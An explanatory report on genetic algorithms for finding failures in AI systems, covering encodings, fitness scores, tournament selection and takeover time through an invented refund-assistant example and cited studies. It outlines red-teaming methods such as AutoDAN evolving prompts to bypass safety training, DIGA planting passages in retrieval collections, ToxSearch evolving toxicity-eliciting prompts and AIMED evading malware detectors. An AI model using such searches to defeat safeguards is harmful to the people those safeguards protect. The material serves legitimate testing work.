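# Genetic algorithms for finding failures in AI systems: selection, mutation, crossover and stopping rules

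## What is a genetic algorithm, and why test an AI system with one?

A genetic algorithm is a search method modeled on natural selection. It keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores each one, builds new candidates by combining and slightly altering those that scored well, and repeats the cycle many times. Engineers mostly use the method to look for good designs or schedules. A tester can instead use tests as the candidates and give high scores to those that bring the AI system close to failing.

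John Holland of the University of Michigan developed the method and described it in a 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. His later article for general readers, *Genetic Algorithms*, described programs that "evolve" and can solve problems even their creators do not fully understand. The method appeals to testers for the same reason, because they don't need to know beforehand which combination of circumstances breaks the system, as long as they can measure how close each test came to breaking it.

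Other researchers had reached similar ideas a little earlier. In his lecture notes, *Essentials of Metaheuristics*, Luke (2009) dates the "evolution strategies" of Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin to the mid-1960s, and cites a 1964 dissertation by Lawrence Fogel as perhaps the first major work in the field. These methods and Holland's are now called evolutionary algorithms. According to Luke, crossover, the step that mixes two parents, distinguishes Holland's genetic algorithm from the others.

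### An example with 20 features

In an invented example that this report will return to, a company wants to test a customer-service assistant built on a language model. The assistant is the system under test, meaning the AI model, agent or vehicle controller whose failures the tester is looking for. The tester describes each test conversation by 20 features that are either on or off, such as whether the customer asks for a refund, whether the return deadline has passed, whether the customer claims that another employee already agreed, and whether the customer changes language halfway through. A simulated customer turns the 20 settings into an actual conversation.

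Each such scenario is an individual, and the current 50 scenarios are the population. The string of 20 ones and zeros that encodes a scenario is its genome, and each position in the string is a gene. After the conversation, a judge (a classifier, a rule or another language model) scores the assistant's behaviour. That score determines the individual's fitness, which measures how close the test came to causing a failure. The search favours high fitness, which means worse behaviour by the assistant. One round of scoring and breeding is a generation. The evaluation budget is the total number of tests the search may run, here 50 individuals times 20 generations, or 1,000 conversations.

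Twenty on/off features give 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible scenarios. Suppose the assistant's only fault is that it promises a refund forbidden by company policy when 12 particular features have certain settings. The other 8 features don't matter, so 2^8 = 256 scenarios trigger the fault, or 1 in 4,096. The tester doesn't know which 12 features matter or which settings trigger the fault. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that the same scenario always produces the same result, which is not always true of real language models.

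The plainest way to spend the budget is random search: draw each test independently, by 20 coin tosses, and learn nothing from earlier scores. A single random test misses the fault with probability 4095/4096. All 1,000 tests miss it with probability

(4095/4096)^1000 ≈ 0.78,

so random search finds the fault with probability of about 0.22. More money helps slowly. A budget of 2,000 conversations raises the chance to 0.39, an even chance takes about 2,840, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 12,300. Working through every scenario would take more than a million. On this problem 0.22 is the figure that a genetic algorithm has to beat.

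### The loop, step by step

Coin tosses set every gene of the first 50 individuals, so the first generation is a small random search with a 1.2 per cent chance of finding the fault. Luke allows testers to include some hand-written scenarios among the 50, but warns that people are often wrong about where the good regions lie and advises keeping a significant part of the first generation random. Luke also advises removing duplicates. In this example, two of the 50 would match in only about one run in 850, but duplicates would be routine with 8 features instead of 20.

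The algorithm then scores each scenario by running it as a conversation with the assistant and recording the number the judge returns. Only this step uses the assistant, and it accounts for nearly all of the computation. The algorithm also saves a copy of the best individual so far, so that later steps cannot lose it.

Next, the algorithm picks parents at random, giving fitter scenarios a better chance. Each scenario goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so a strong one may become a parent several times in one generation, while many weak ones never do. Selection methods differ in how strongly they favour the fittest scenarios.

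Crossover copies two parents and swaps part of one copy for the matching part of the other. If the cut falls after gene 8, one child gets genes 1 to 8 from the first parent and genes 9 to 20 from the second, and the other child gets the rest. When each parent has a different subset of the 12 critical settings right, crossover is meant to produce a child with both subsets, but a child can just as easily end up with neither.

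Mutation then flips an occasional gene in each child at random. It is needed because crossover only rearranges gene values the population already contains. If all 50 scenarios have gene 7 switched off, crossover cannot switch it on.

The algorithm repeats the last three steps until it has 25 pairs of children, 50 in all, which replace the parents. This is the classical form of replacement, which Luke describes. (In the October 2009 edition, one line of Luke's pseudocode mistakenly adds each pair of children to the old population; the accompanying text correctly starts from an empty one.) In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a recent survey, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more general version in which parents and children compete for places in the next generation. Letting parents survive protects good tests, but it also carries a risk that Luke describes for evolution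 strategies. One very fit parent can beat everything else generation after generation, until the whole population consists of its close descendants.

The cycle ends when the search succeeds or runs out of time. In the example, it runs for at most 20 generations, including the random first one, so breeding happens at most 19 times.

Fifty individuals evolving in this way differ from 50 separate searches because, according to Luke, the candidates influence one another. A good scenario pushes out poor ones and passes parts of itself into new ones. A single search that improves one scenario step by step might get stuck at a dead end, but a population can hold several partial answers at once, as long as its members remain different.

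### What suits the method to black-box systems

Many methods for finding a model's failures rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much, and in which direction, the output would change if each input changed slightly. Calculating one normally requires access to the model's internals. Testers call a model a black box when they lack this access, as when they can reach an assistant only through its chat window. Dong and colleagues note that deployed models may expose only labels, scores or generated responses. A genetic algorithm can work with these outputs alone, provided the tester has a way to turn them into a fitness score.

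Discrete inputs cause a second difficulty for gradients, which describe the effect of small changes. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, whereas a customer either asks for a refund or doesn't. Dong and colleagues list prompts, retrieved documents and AI agents' action sequences as cases where usable gradient information is difficult or impossible to obtain. A genetic algorithm can still flip a gene or exchange two blocks of genes in any of these cases, once somebody has written operators that fit the encoding.

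Genetic algorithms are also practical because the 50 tests in one generation do not depend on each other and can run at the same time. If a conversation takes two minutes, running 1,000 of them one after another takes about 33 hours. With 50 running at a time, the 20 generations take 40 minutes, plus a trivial amount of time for breeding. NIST (2016), the US standards institute, shows its own version of this parallel loop in slides about Koala, a simulator of a cloud-computing service. The genetic algorithm proposes a population of simulator settings, in which each parameter has a minimum, a maximum and a precision. Many copies of the simulator run in parallel, and selection then acts on what the slides call "anti-fitness", a name that reflects the reversal of the algorithm's usual purpose.

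Random search has all of these advantages too. It needs no gradients, handles discrete inputs, and is even easier to run in parallel, since all 1,000 tests could start at once instead of waiting for the previous generation. The only reason to choose a genetic algorithm over random search is therefore that it uses the scores of earlier tests to choose later ones.

A genetic algorithm therefore helps only if its scores are graded, so that they separate a conversation in which the assistant nearly made a forbidden promise from one in which it never came close. Suppose the judge of the refund conversations returned only 1 for a forbidden promise and 0 for anything else. Almost 99 times in 100, every member of the first generation would score 0. Selection would then pick parents at random, crossover would mix random genes with other random genes, and the search would find a failure only by luck.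 It would do no better than the random search above, and probably a little worse, because related individuals partly repeat one another's tests.

The other requirement is a budget large enough for several generations. With money for only 50 tests, the tester gets just a random first generation. A budget may cover a thousand short conversations with a language model but not a thousand runs of a detailed vehicle simulator, each lasting hours. Dong and colleagues describe training a cheaper approximation of the evaluation and using it in place of some of the real tests. This saves money only to the extent that the approximation ranks the tests correctly.

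### First attempts on autonomous systems

The idea of testing intelligent machines with genetic algorithms dates from the early 1990s, and much of the early work came from the US Navy. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington ran an autonomous vehicle's software controller in a simulator and subjected it to faults. A genetic algorithm searched for combinations of faults that made the controller do something noteworthy. The approach is broadly the same as in the refund example, with faults in place of conversation features.

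A group at the Navy's aircraft test centre in Patuxent River, Maryland, took up the same idea because of Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating expert systems (programs that apply the rules of human specialists) meant to help a fighter pilot in combat. No rigorous method existed for testing such a system, and the number of situations it might meet was practically infinite. In *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation* (1994), Davies, McMaster and Stark asked whether a genetic algorithm could run "in reverse" and produce the cases on which the system performed worst. They wrote that nobody had used genetic algorithms for testing before, although their references include a 1992 conference paper by Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong on the adaptive testing of vehicle controllers.

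The results were modest. On an abstract geometric warm-up problem, the algorithm found the best answer after examining less than 2 per cent of the possibilities, but a percentage of the space is a poor guide to how much testing is needed. In the refund example, 2 per cent would be about 21,000 conversations, and a random search of that many would find the fault more than 99 times in 100.

The main experiments evolved flight paths for a hostile interceptor against a simulated fighter escort, and did not involve Pilot's Associate. Each path was encoded as values of thrust, roll, pitch and yaw at successive moments. The first fitness function measured only distance to the target. The population converged quickly, but some of the solutions had aircraft flying below ground level. Davies and colleagues then limited speeds and other parameters to realistic values. They also changed the fitness function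 so that the interceptor had to approach at a low angle as well and, within two miles, be inside a 60-degree cone from which it could make a kill. In the time available, on a Macintosh II desktop computer, the search never found a path into the cone. It got stuck at local optima, which are paths that score better than all similar paths but are not the best overall.

Davies and colleagues expected that longer runs would have found the cone eventually, "albeit inefficiently from a tester's standpoint". They compared the problem to finding a needle in a haystack, because good solutions occupy a tiny, isolated part of the search space and scores elsewhere give little indication of where to look. But they mainly blamed their own set-up. The encoding allowed every conceivable path through the region, so most of the computing went into discovering that an interceptor must approach its target, which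 testers already know.

Their remedies were to encode tests so that impossible ones cannot be represented, which removes the need for a penalty to weed them out, and to hold fixed whatever would not vary in reality. They also wanted the tool to save a snapshot of the population whenever its overall fitness changed markedly, because a small local weakness can matter to a tester as much as the worst case. Without snapshots, the tests that expose such a weakness may disappear from the population during a long run before anyone has looked at them.

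## How does a possible failure become genes and a score?

The tester first has to decide which parts of a test the algorithm may change and which number it should try to raise. The flight-path experiments at Patuxent River had trouble with both decisions.

### What one gene stands for, and how bad tests stay out

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a picture that a classifier labels correctly and looks for a barely visible change that makes the classifier give a particular wrong label. Each gene is the change to one colour value of one pixel, and the tester limits the size of each change. The first generation consists of copies of the picture with random noise within that limit. If a mutation takes a gene past the limit, the algorithm sets the gene back to the limit, which is called clipping. Every changed picture is therefore a valid test, provided the limit is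 small enough that a person still sees the same object.

Image genomes are long because a colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Alzantot and colleagues calculate that a rival method, which estimates the gradient by nudging every value, would need 536,406 queries for a single step. A genetic algorithm avoids those queries but still has to search the same space, so *GenAttack* reduces the number of dimensions for pictures of this size. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), the search starts from the largest changes allowed and mutation only flips the sign of one pixel's change, so each gene in effect has two settings, like the on/off switches in the refund example. Dong and colleagues describe the One Pixel Attack, which evolves the positions and colours of a few pixels, and SparseEvo, which evolves a mask marking the pixels to alter.

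When the input is text, a gene is the word at one position in a sentence, and mutation swaps it for another word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) is an early example. Text has no equivalent of the pixel limit, because one small word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so testers restrict which replacements are permitted. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) draws replacements from GloVe embeddings, which represent words as points and place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Words that occur in similar contexts can still have different meanings, as "good" and "bad" do. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), describes a further filter in which a language model ranks the candidates by how well they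 fit the surrounding sentence.

Such lists can still include words that don't fit the sentence. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) shows a scathing film review rewritten by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm replaced "please" with "invited" and "waste of time" with "debris of time", and the classifier now labels the review positive. A person can still tell that the reviewer hated the film, so the classifier is wrong, but nobody would write the review that way.

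Asking people is the only sure way to check whether a rewritten text is a valid test. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), three workers voted on the sentiment of each rewritten text, which counted as valid if their label matched the original's. The paper also found that when a genetic algorithm chose the words, grammatical errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent in long film reviews and by 9 to 25 per cent in a task built from short sentences, where each swap affects a larger share of the text.

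**Roads.** Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, test a simulated car's lane-keeping system by evolving the road. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) A gene is a control point on the map, and a smooth curve through all the points gives the road. Many sets of points give no usable road, so the program applies four rules before it runs the simulator:

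- the road must start and end in different places;
- it must lie wholly inside the map;
- it must not cross itself;
- it must have no bend so sharp that the car is forced into the opposite lane.

Without the last rule, the search would soon find failures caused only by bends that no car could take. When crossover produces an invalid road, the program tries other cutting points, up to five attempts in all. If every attempt fails, it uses the two parents instead. Failed attempts waste little computing, since checking a road's geometry takes far less than simulating a drive.

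*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents driving scenarios with genes that include the type, position, direction and speed of each surrounding vehicle or pedestrian, as well as the weather and light. The car under test and its route stay fixed. Every gene has a permitted range, but values that are reasonable individually can still combine into an unrealistic traffic pattern. The search therefore starts from scenarios recorded in earlier runs of the system, and the fitness function subtracts a penalty as a scenario moves away from them. Testers can adjust this penalty. A strong one keeps the failures believable, but it also steers the search away from rare situations missing from the records.

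Some methods treat the whole prompt as the individual, without dividing it into genes. The EvoTox tool in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) keeps a single prompt and mutates it by having a language model rephrase it. *ToxSearch* (2025) keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model for both mutation and crossover.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) works more like the refund example. It describes a user's request by its content (the kind of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating), style (polite, slangy, indirect) and perturbations (missing words, misspellings). Each feature is a gene, and a language model turns the list of features into a sentence. Ordered features such as ratings become numbers on a scale, while unordered ones such as venue types get index numbers whose order means nothing, so the two kinds need different operators. Rules then repair contradictory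 combinations, for example by deleting the cuisine from a request for a car repair shop. The in-car navigation test used 13 features, which gave 11,664,000 combinations. A safety test used 8 features and had only 5,600 combinations, so a run of 1,000 tests could cover almost a fifth of them.

Feature genes make a failure easier to explain because the tester can see which settings the failing requests share. Whole-prompt search can reach wordings that no feature list covers. Feature genes depend on the language model that writes the sentence. If the model does not follow the instruction to be indirect, the gene for indirectness has no effect. The model may also write nearly the same sentence for different genomes, and Sorokin and colleagues delete these near-duplicates.

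*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) evolves ways of altering a text instead of the text itself. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes. For example, a few typing errors in a product review should not change its classification from positive to negative. Each gene is one such relation or a combination of up to four, such as deleting a character and swapping two others. Each individual is a small test suite of 3 to 30 genes.

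Hyun and colleagues multiply the success rate by the similarity between the original and the altered text, to keep out garbled text. In their example, a light alteration changes the model's answer on 33 per cent of texts and has a similarity of 0.87, so it scores 0.29. Heavy deletion changes 68 per cent of the answers but scores 0.07, because its similarity is 0.11.

### Turning behaviour into a number

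A classifier that reports probabilities gives the tester a ready-made score. *GenAttack* uses

fitness = log(probability of the target label) − log(sum of the probabilities of all other labels).

With natural logarithms, a target probability of 0.01 scores −4.6, 0.02 scores −3.9 and 0.5 scores 0. Above 0, the target label is certainly the model's top prediction, and when there are many labels it can be the top prediction at a lower score. Alzantot and colleagues took logarithms for numerical stability, but the choice also helps the search. Their selection method responds to the size of differences in fitness, and a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 increases the score by about as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.02, so early progress affects selection long before the label changes. If any wrong answer will do, the tester can use the score in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian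 Neural Networks*, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability.

For lane-keeping tests, Moghadam and colleagues calculate the score as half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre. They minimise this score, as many testing tools do, and reversing its sign gives a fitness to maximise. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays 1.5 metres from the centre scores 0.5, and one that strays 1.9 metres scores 0.1. Their experiments used a separate criterion for the verdict, counting a test as a failure only when more than 85 or 95 per cent of the car's outline lay outside the lane. The score therefore shows progress towards a failure well before the verdict changes.

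Engineers can also derive a score from a written requirement. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022) gives the example of a car whose speed must stay below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds. The sign of the score shows whether the car met the requirement, and the size shows by how much it met or missed it. On the usual reading, a top speed of 95 mph scores 25, 118 mph scores 2, and 125 mph scores −5. The same method works for collisions. If the car must keep a gap above zero to every other vehicle, the score is the smallest gap during the drive.

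When nobody can write down what correct driving would be, Yousefizadeh and colleagues compare two versions of the same driving system. They search for scenarios in which the old and new versions break a rule, such as slowing down when visibility drops, to different degrees. This exposes the effects of an update without anyone having to define the ideal speed.

Language models mostly produce text, so another program has to supply the score. *ToxSearch* sends each response to Perspective, Google's moderation service, and uses its toxicity score between 0 and 1. It scores each prompt only once, although the same prompt could produce a milder or more toxic response the next time. The later ToxSearch-S, described in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), multiplies the score by 0.85 when the response is a refusal, which it recognises by length, final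 punctuation and a list of 78 fixed patterns. A refusal with a toxicity score of 0.40 drops to 0.34 and still ranks above an actual answer at 0.30, so the penalty changes the order only when the scores are close.

Toxicity services don't measure whether a restaurant recommendation was right, so Sorokin and colleagues use a language model as a judge. For navigation, they also compare the recommended venue with the request numerically. They then count a test as a failure if its scores cross a threshold. A score can show that an answer was almost wrong, but it can also rise because the judge made a mistake.

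### Flat scores and deceptive scores

The pass/fail score in the refund example is 0 for every test that doesn't trigger the fault, even the 3,072 scenarios with 11 of the 12 critical settings right. Until a test triggers the fault, selection therefore has no basis for favoring one test over another.

Now suppose each correct setting brings the assistant one step closer to the promise, and the judge can grade those steps from 0 to 12. A random scenario scores 6 on average. In about 98 runs out of 100, the first generation of 50 will contain at least one scenario that scores 9 or more, and selection can choose it as a parent. The better judge doesn't help random search, whose chance of finding the fault stays at 0.22.

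With partial credit this regular, the tester would not need a population. The tester could start from any scenario, flip the 20 genes one at a time, keep each flip that raises the score, and reach the fault within 21 conversations. Real scores are seldom this regular. If the judge has only five grades and moves up one for every three correct settings, scenarios with 9, 10 and 11 right all get the same grade, and the search must get the last three settings right with no increase in grade for the first or second. Features also interact, so a setting may help only in combination with others.

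A tester who sees only labels can get a graded score in two ways. The first is to run each individual on many inputs and use the share that fail as its score. Hyun and colleagues use 50 texts at a time, so the score can take 51 values even though each result is only pass or fail.

The other way is to find any failure first, however crude, and then improve it. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) picks 30 per cent of the positions in a text at random and replaces the words there with synonyms one by one until the label changes. It then restores original words as long as the text still fools the classifier. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the image methods SparseEvo and EvoIBA also use only the top label. Among images that already fool the classifier, SparseEvo searches for ones with fewer altered pixels and EvoIBA for ones with a smaller overall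 change. This approach depends on a crude failure being easy to find. That is usually the case for images, because one can keep changing an image until the label flips, but the refund fault has no crude version to start from.

A deceptive score is worse than a flat one because it rises as the search moves away from the failure. Suppose the judge gives points for apologetic language, on the theory that an apologetic assistant is about to give in. Suppose also that angry customers draw the most apologies, but the failure occurs only with a calm one. Selection will fill the population with angry customers until the gene for calm has almost disappeared. Mutation occasionally brings it back, but each time the calm scenario scores worse than its neighbours and leaves few descendants. The genetic algorithm may well end up below 0.22 here, because it keeps sampling the wrong region while random search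 samples everywhere.

Formica and colleagues warn of this danger in scores that engineers write by hand, which can concentrate a search where there are no failures. For the 120 mph requirement, one of their example scores is average braking minus average throttle. Minimising it favours hard acceleration and little braking, which is a sensible way to exceed the limit. The same score would steer a search away from a fault that appears only under braking.

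Their remedy is a weighted average of the hand-written score and the one derived from the requirement. On 39 combinations of requirements and input assumptions for seven simulated systems, two versions of this average produced 7.9 and 11.9 per cent more failure-revealing tests than the derived score alone, and 8.1 and 12.1 per cent more than the hand-written score alone. The gains are useful though modest, and they depend on engineers already having a fair idea of where their system is weak.

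### Several scores at once

A tester often wants a test to be good in more than one respect, such as provoking a serious promise and involving a believable customer. If the scores are combined in a weighted sum, the tester must decide in advance how much of one quality to trade for another. A weighted sum also rules out some compromises. If three tests score (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), no choice of weights ranks the (4, 4) test first.

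Pareto dominance avoids the exchange rate. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The tests that no other test dominates form the Pareto front. Take six tests, with seriousness first and believability second:

| Test | Scores | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | none | 1 |
| B | (7, 5) | none | 1 |
| C | (6, 6) | none | 1 |
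| D | (2, 9) | none | 1 |
| E | (5, 4) | B, C | 2 |
| F | (1, 3) | B, C, D, E | 3 |

NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that Sorokin and colleagues use, bases its selection on this ranking. It pools the parents and their children and sorts them into fronts. The first front contains the non-dominated tests, the second contains those that become non-dominated once the first is removed, and so on. The algorithm then fills the next generation one front at a time until a front no longer fits.

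Suppose the six tests above are three parents and three children, so only three can survive. The first front has four members, so NSGA-II compares their crowding distances, which measure how much empty space surrounds each test. For each score, it divides the gap between the test's two neighbours on the front by the front's whole range, then adds the results. B lies between A and C, so its distance is (9 − 6)/7 + (6 − 1)/8 ≈ 1.05. C lies between B and D and gets (7 − 2)/7 + (9 − 5)/8 ≈ 1.21. A and D are at the ends of the front and get an infinite distance, which protects them. A, C and D survive because B has the smallest distance. When NSGA-II later picks parents, it prefers tests from better fronts and uses crowding distance to break ties.

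Because the end points are protected, D survives ahead of B, even though it involves a very believable customer and hardly any misbehaviour. If one of the scores is unrelated to failure, the search will spend part of its budget on pleasant conversations in which nothing goes wrong. Dong and colleagues also point out that a spread of trade-offs doesn't guarantee a spread of different failures. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) pursue variety directly by making a test's distance from earlier failures a separate score.

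It is less clear in practice than in theory that Pareto methods beat a weighted sum. Hyun and colleagues wanted to find many failures using few tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). On two language models from 2024, they compared a genetic algorithm that used an equally weighted sum with three multi-objective algorithms, NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/D. MOEA/D reached the best fitness values and the weighted sum came closest to it, but MOEA/D also had the most computing overhead. On text summarisation, it covered the smallest range of trade-offs of the three multi-objective algorithms. A tester who knows how much of one objective to trade for another can reasonably start with the weighted sum.

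### What existing methods evolve and what they need to see

Dong and colleagues compare attack methods by what evolves, what the score rewards and what feedback the method requires. Besides the image methods, their examples include AIMED, which alters malicious programs to evade detectors; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts meant to bypass a language model's safety training; and DIGA, which writes passages to plant in the document collection that a model consults. Some of these methods use algorithms related to the genetic algorithm, but their designers have to make the same choices.

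| Method | What evolves | What the score rewards | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | Changes to pixel values | High odds of the target label | Label probabilities |
| One Pixel Attack | Positions and colours of a few pixels | A shift in label probability | Label probabilities |
| EvoIBA | Changes to an image | A smaller change that still fools the model | Top label only |
| SparseEvo | Mask of altered pixels | Fewer altered pixels that still fool the model | Top label only |
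| AIMED | Sequences of edits to a program file | Evasion, a working program, similarity | Scanner results, a test run, file comparison |
| AutoDAN | Prompts | Likelihood of a chosen reply | Token probabilities |
| DIGA | Passages of text | Similarity to typical queries | The search component's embeddings |

None of these scores needs a gradient, but as the last column shows, some need data that a black-box system may not expose. AutoDAN's score needs the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of a reply, and DIGA's needs the numerical representations inside a search component. Someone who can reach the system only through a chat window has neither, and must score the visible reply with a separate judge, as *ToxSearch* and *STELLAR* do.

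Searching for failures in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, requires broader feedback because harm may appear several actions after the input that caused it. Dong and colleagues cite T-MAP, which scores prompts by the sequence of tool calls they lead to, and argue that future scores must track a prompt's effects through retrieval, tools and longer runs.

They also find that existing studies often change the encoding, the score, the feedback and the query budget all at once. When a new method finds more failures than an old one, the genetic algorithm may therefore account for little of the improvement.

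## How do tournaments and elitism choose which tests survive?

Once every test has a score, the algorithm chooses which tests become parents. Tournament selection is a compromise between always choosing the best test and ignoring the scores, and the tournament size determines which of the two it is closer to.

### Drawing a few tests and taking the best

Goldberg and Deb (1991) describe tournament selection in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. The algorithm draws k individuals at random, where k is the tournament size, takes the best of them as a parent, and repeats until it has enough parents. In the refund example, it draws k of the 50 scenarios and makes the highest-scoring one a parent, repeating this 50 times to get 50 parents.

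In a tournament with replacement, each scenario goes back into the pool before the next draw, so the same scenario can come up twice. One draw from a population of N misses the best scenario with probability 1 − 1/N, and all k draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The best scenario wins whenever at least one draw hits it, so

P(best wins) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

In a population of N = 50, with tournament entrants drawn at random with replacement, the best scenario wins a given tournament with probability 0.040, 0.078 or 0.132 when the tournament size k is 2, 4 or 7. Over 50 tournaments, it fills about 2.0, 3.9 or 6.6 parent places on average.

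When entrants are drawn without replacement, all k are different. The best scenario then wins with probability k/N, which gives 2, 4 and 7 places. This hardly changes the chances of the top-ranked scenarios, but the k − 1 worst can no longer win at all. *HypoEvolve* (2026), a genetic algorithm in which language models write and refine scientific hypotheses, draws two different candidates for each tournament, so every candidate except the weakest can reproduce.

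A program can also draw without replacement across tournaments by shuffling the whole population, splitting it into pairs and letting each pair compete. Two shuffles fill the 50 places, and the best scenario wins exactly twice. With independent tournaments, it wins twice on average, but there is a 13 per cent chance (0.98^100) that none of the 100 draws picks it, in which case it leaves no children.

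Selection pressure is how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. Miller and Goldberg point out in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* that it rises with tournament size. The table shows this for the first generation of the refund example with the 0-to-12 judge, where the average scenario scores 6.

| Tournament size | Places for the best scenario | Places for the 25th of 50 | Share of places for the worse half | Average score of a parent |
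|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 13% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 6% | 7.8 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 1% | 8.3 |

Increasing the tournament size from 2 to 7 raises the average parent's score by 1.3 points, but it leaves the lower-scoring half of the population with almost no chance of breeding.

Selection also discards tests when all the scores are equal. If every scenario scores 0 and the algorithm breaks ties at random, each scenario has a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of filling none of the 50 places and so leaving no children. The variety lost in this way returns only through mutation. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies this effect, known as genetic drift or selection noise, in tournaments and in the two older methods described below.

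### How quickly one test takes over

Goldberg and Deb compared selection methods by their takeover time. Günter Rudolph later defined this as the expected number of rounds of selection needed for copies of the best individual to fill the population, starting from a single copy.

Let Q be the share of the population that is not the best individual. Another individual can win a tournament only if none of the k draws is the best one, which happens with probability Q^k. The expected share of these other individuals in the next generation is therefore Q^k, and after t generations it is the starting share raised to the power k^t. In the refund example, the starting share is 0.98. With tournaments of size 2, the best scenario's share rises from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 15, 28, 48, 73 and 92 per cent over seven generations, and passes 99 per cent in the eighth.

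Goldberg and Deb treat the takeover as complete when only one other individual is left. For large populations this gives

takeover time ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln k.

For N = 50, takeover takes about 7.6 generations when k is 2, 3.8 when k is 4 and 2.7 when k is 7. Takeover time grows more slowly than the population. With 500 scenarios and k = 2, it is about 11.6 generations.

The formula assumes that crossover and mutation never alter a copy, no better individual appears, scores never change, and shares exactly match their expected values. A real run breaks all of these assumptions, and Goldberg and Deb warn that a takeover in a few generations does not mean the search finds the best possible answer in that time. They offer the takeover time as a guide to how long a run can last before mutation becomes the main source of new candidates. The refund example breeds 19 times, and with k = 7, selection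 has used up the first generation's variety after about three of those rounds.

Suppose the best scenario in the first generation has 9 of the 12 critical settings right. The three it lacks almost certainly exist elsewhere in the population, but in scenarios with lower scores. With a tournament size of k = 7, copies of the best scenario are expected to make up 63 per cent of the population after two rounds. Unless crossover combines the three missing settings with the other nine before then, the result is premature convergence, in which the missing settings disappear and only mutation can restore them.

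A fast takeover is also a problem for a tester, though not for an engineer looking for one good design, because it can eliminate scenarios that lead to other faults. Suppose the second-best scenario is close to a different fault. With k = 7, its expected share of the population grows from 2 per cent to 12 and then 24, but falls to 0.1 per cent in the third round because nearly every tournament then contains a copy of the best scenario. With k = 2, its share peaks at 25 per cent in the fifth generation and is below 1 per cent in the eighth. Small tournaments keep the second-best scenario in the population longer, but keeping it permanently requires separate species or an archive. Testing each exact copy of the best scenario also takes another conversation, which provides no new information if the assistant always responds in the same way.

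In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) evolved three-dimensional shapes with Google's Gemini model as the judge. They paired up 16 shapes, kept the 8 winners and added one mutated child of each. They warn that this puts very high selection pressure on a small population. When the target was a diatom, a microscopic alga with a porous, glassy shell, the search often got stuck on spiky shapes like sea urchins, which Gemini kept choosing for their detail. To add variety, two of the eight tournaments rewarded visual complexity instead of likeness to the target every 20 generations, but runs still got stuck. A judge of conversations could also keep rewarding one kind of near-failure that never turns into a failure.

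Very weak selection pressure also wastes evaluations. Anand (2026), in *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models*, offers a rare comparison of two genetic algorithms that differ only in how they choose parents. Both search for which parts of a small language model to store at 2, 4 or 8 bits per weight, using no more memory than storing every weight at 4 bits. One uses tournaments of size 2. The other picks parents from a neighbourhood that places weak candidates next to strong ones, in case a weak candidate contains one good choice. A third search samples at random. Each search scored 500 candidates in each of ten runs.

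The tournament search improved on uniform storage in all ten runs, for both news and film reviews. The mixed neighbourhood improved on uniform storage in five runs on news and tied in the other five, and its average gain on film reviews was close to zero. Random sampling never beat uniform storage. The gains were in predicting text. On 400 science questions, the model chosen from the tournament runs answered 156 correctly, compared with 163 for uniform storage. The evidence is limited because it comes from one author and one small model, and the candidates were not tests. Still, the results suggest that including weak parents for variety can make a search less effective.

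### Choosing by score or by rank

The canonical genetic algorithm uses fitness-proportional selection, in which an individual's chance of being picked as a parent in each draw equals its score divided by the total of all scores. In the first generation of the refund example, where the average score is 6, a scenario that scores 9 gets on average 9/6 = 1.5 of the 50 parent places. Later, when the average has risen to 10, a scenario that scores 11 gets only 1.1. Selection therefore favors the better tests less strongly late in the search, when it is important to separate good tests from slightly better ones. A tournament of size 2 gives the top-scoring scenario, if there are no ties, about 2 places in either case.

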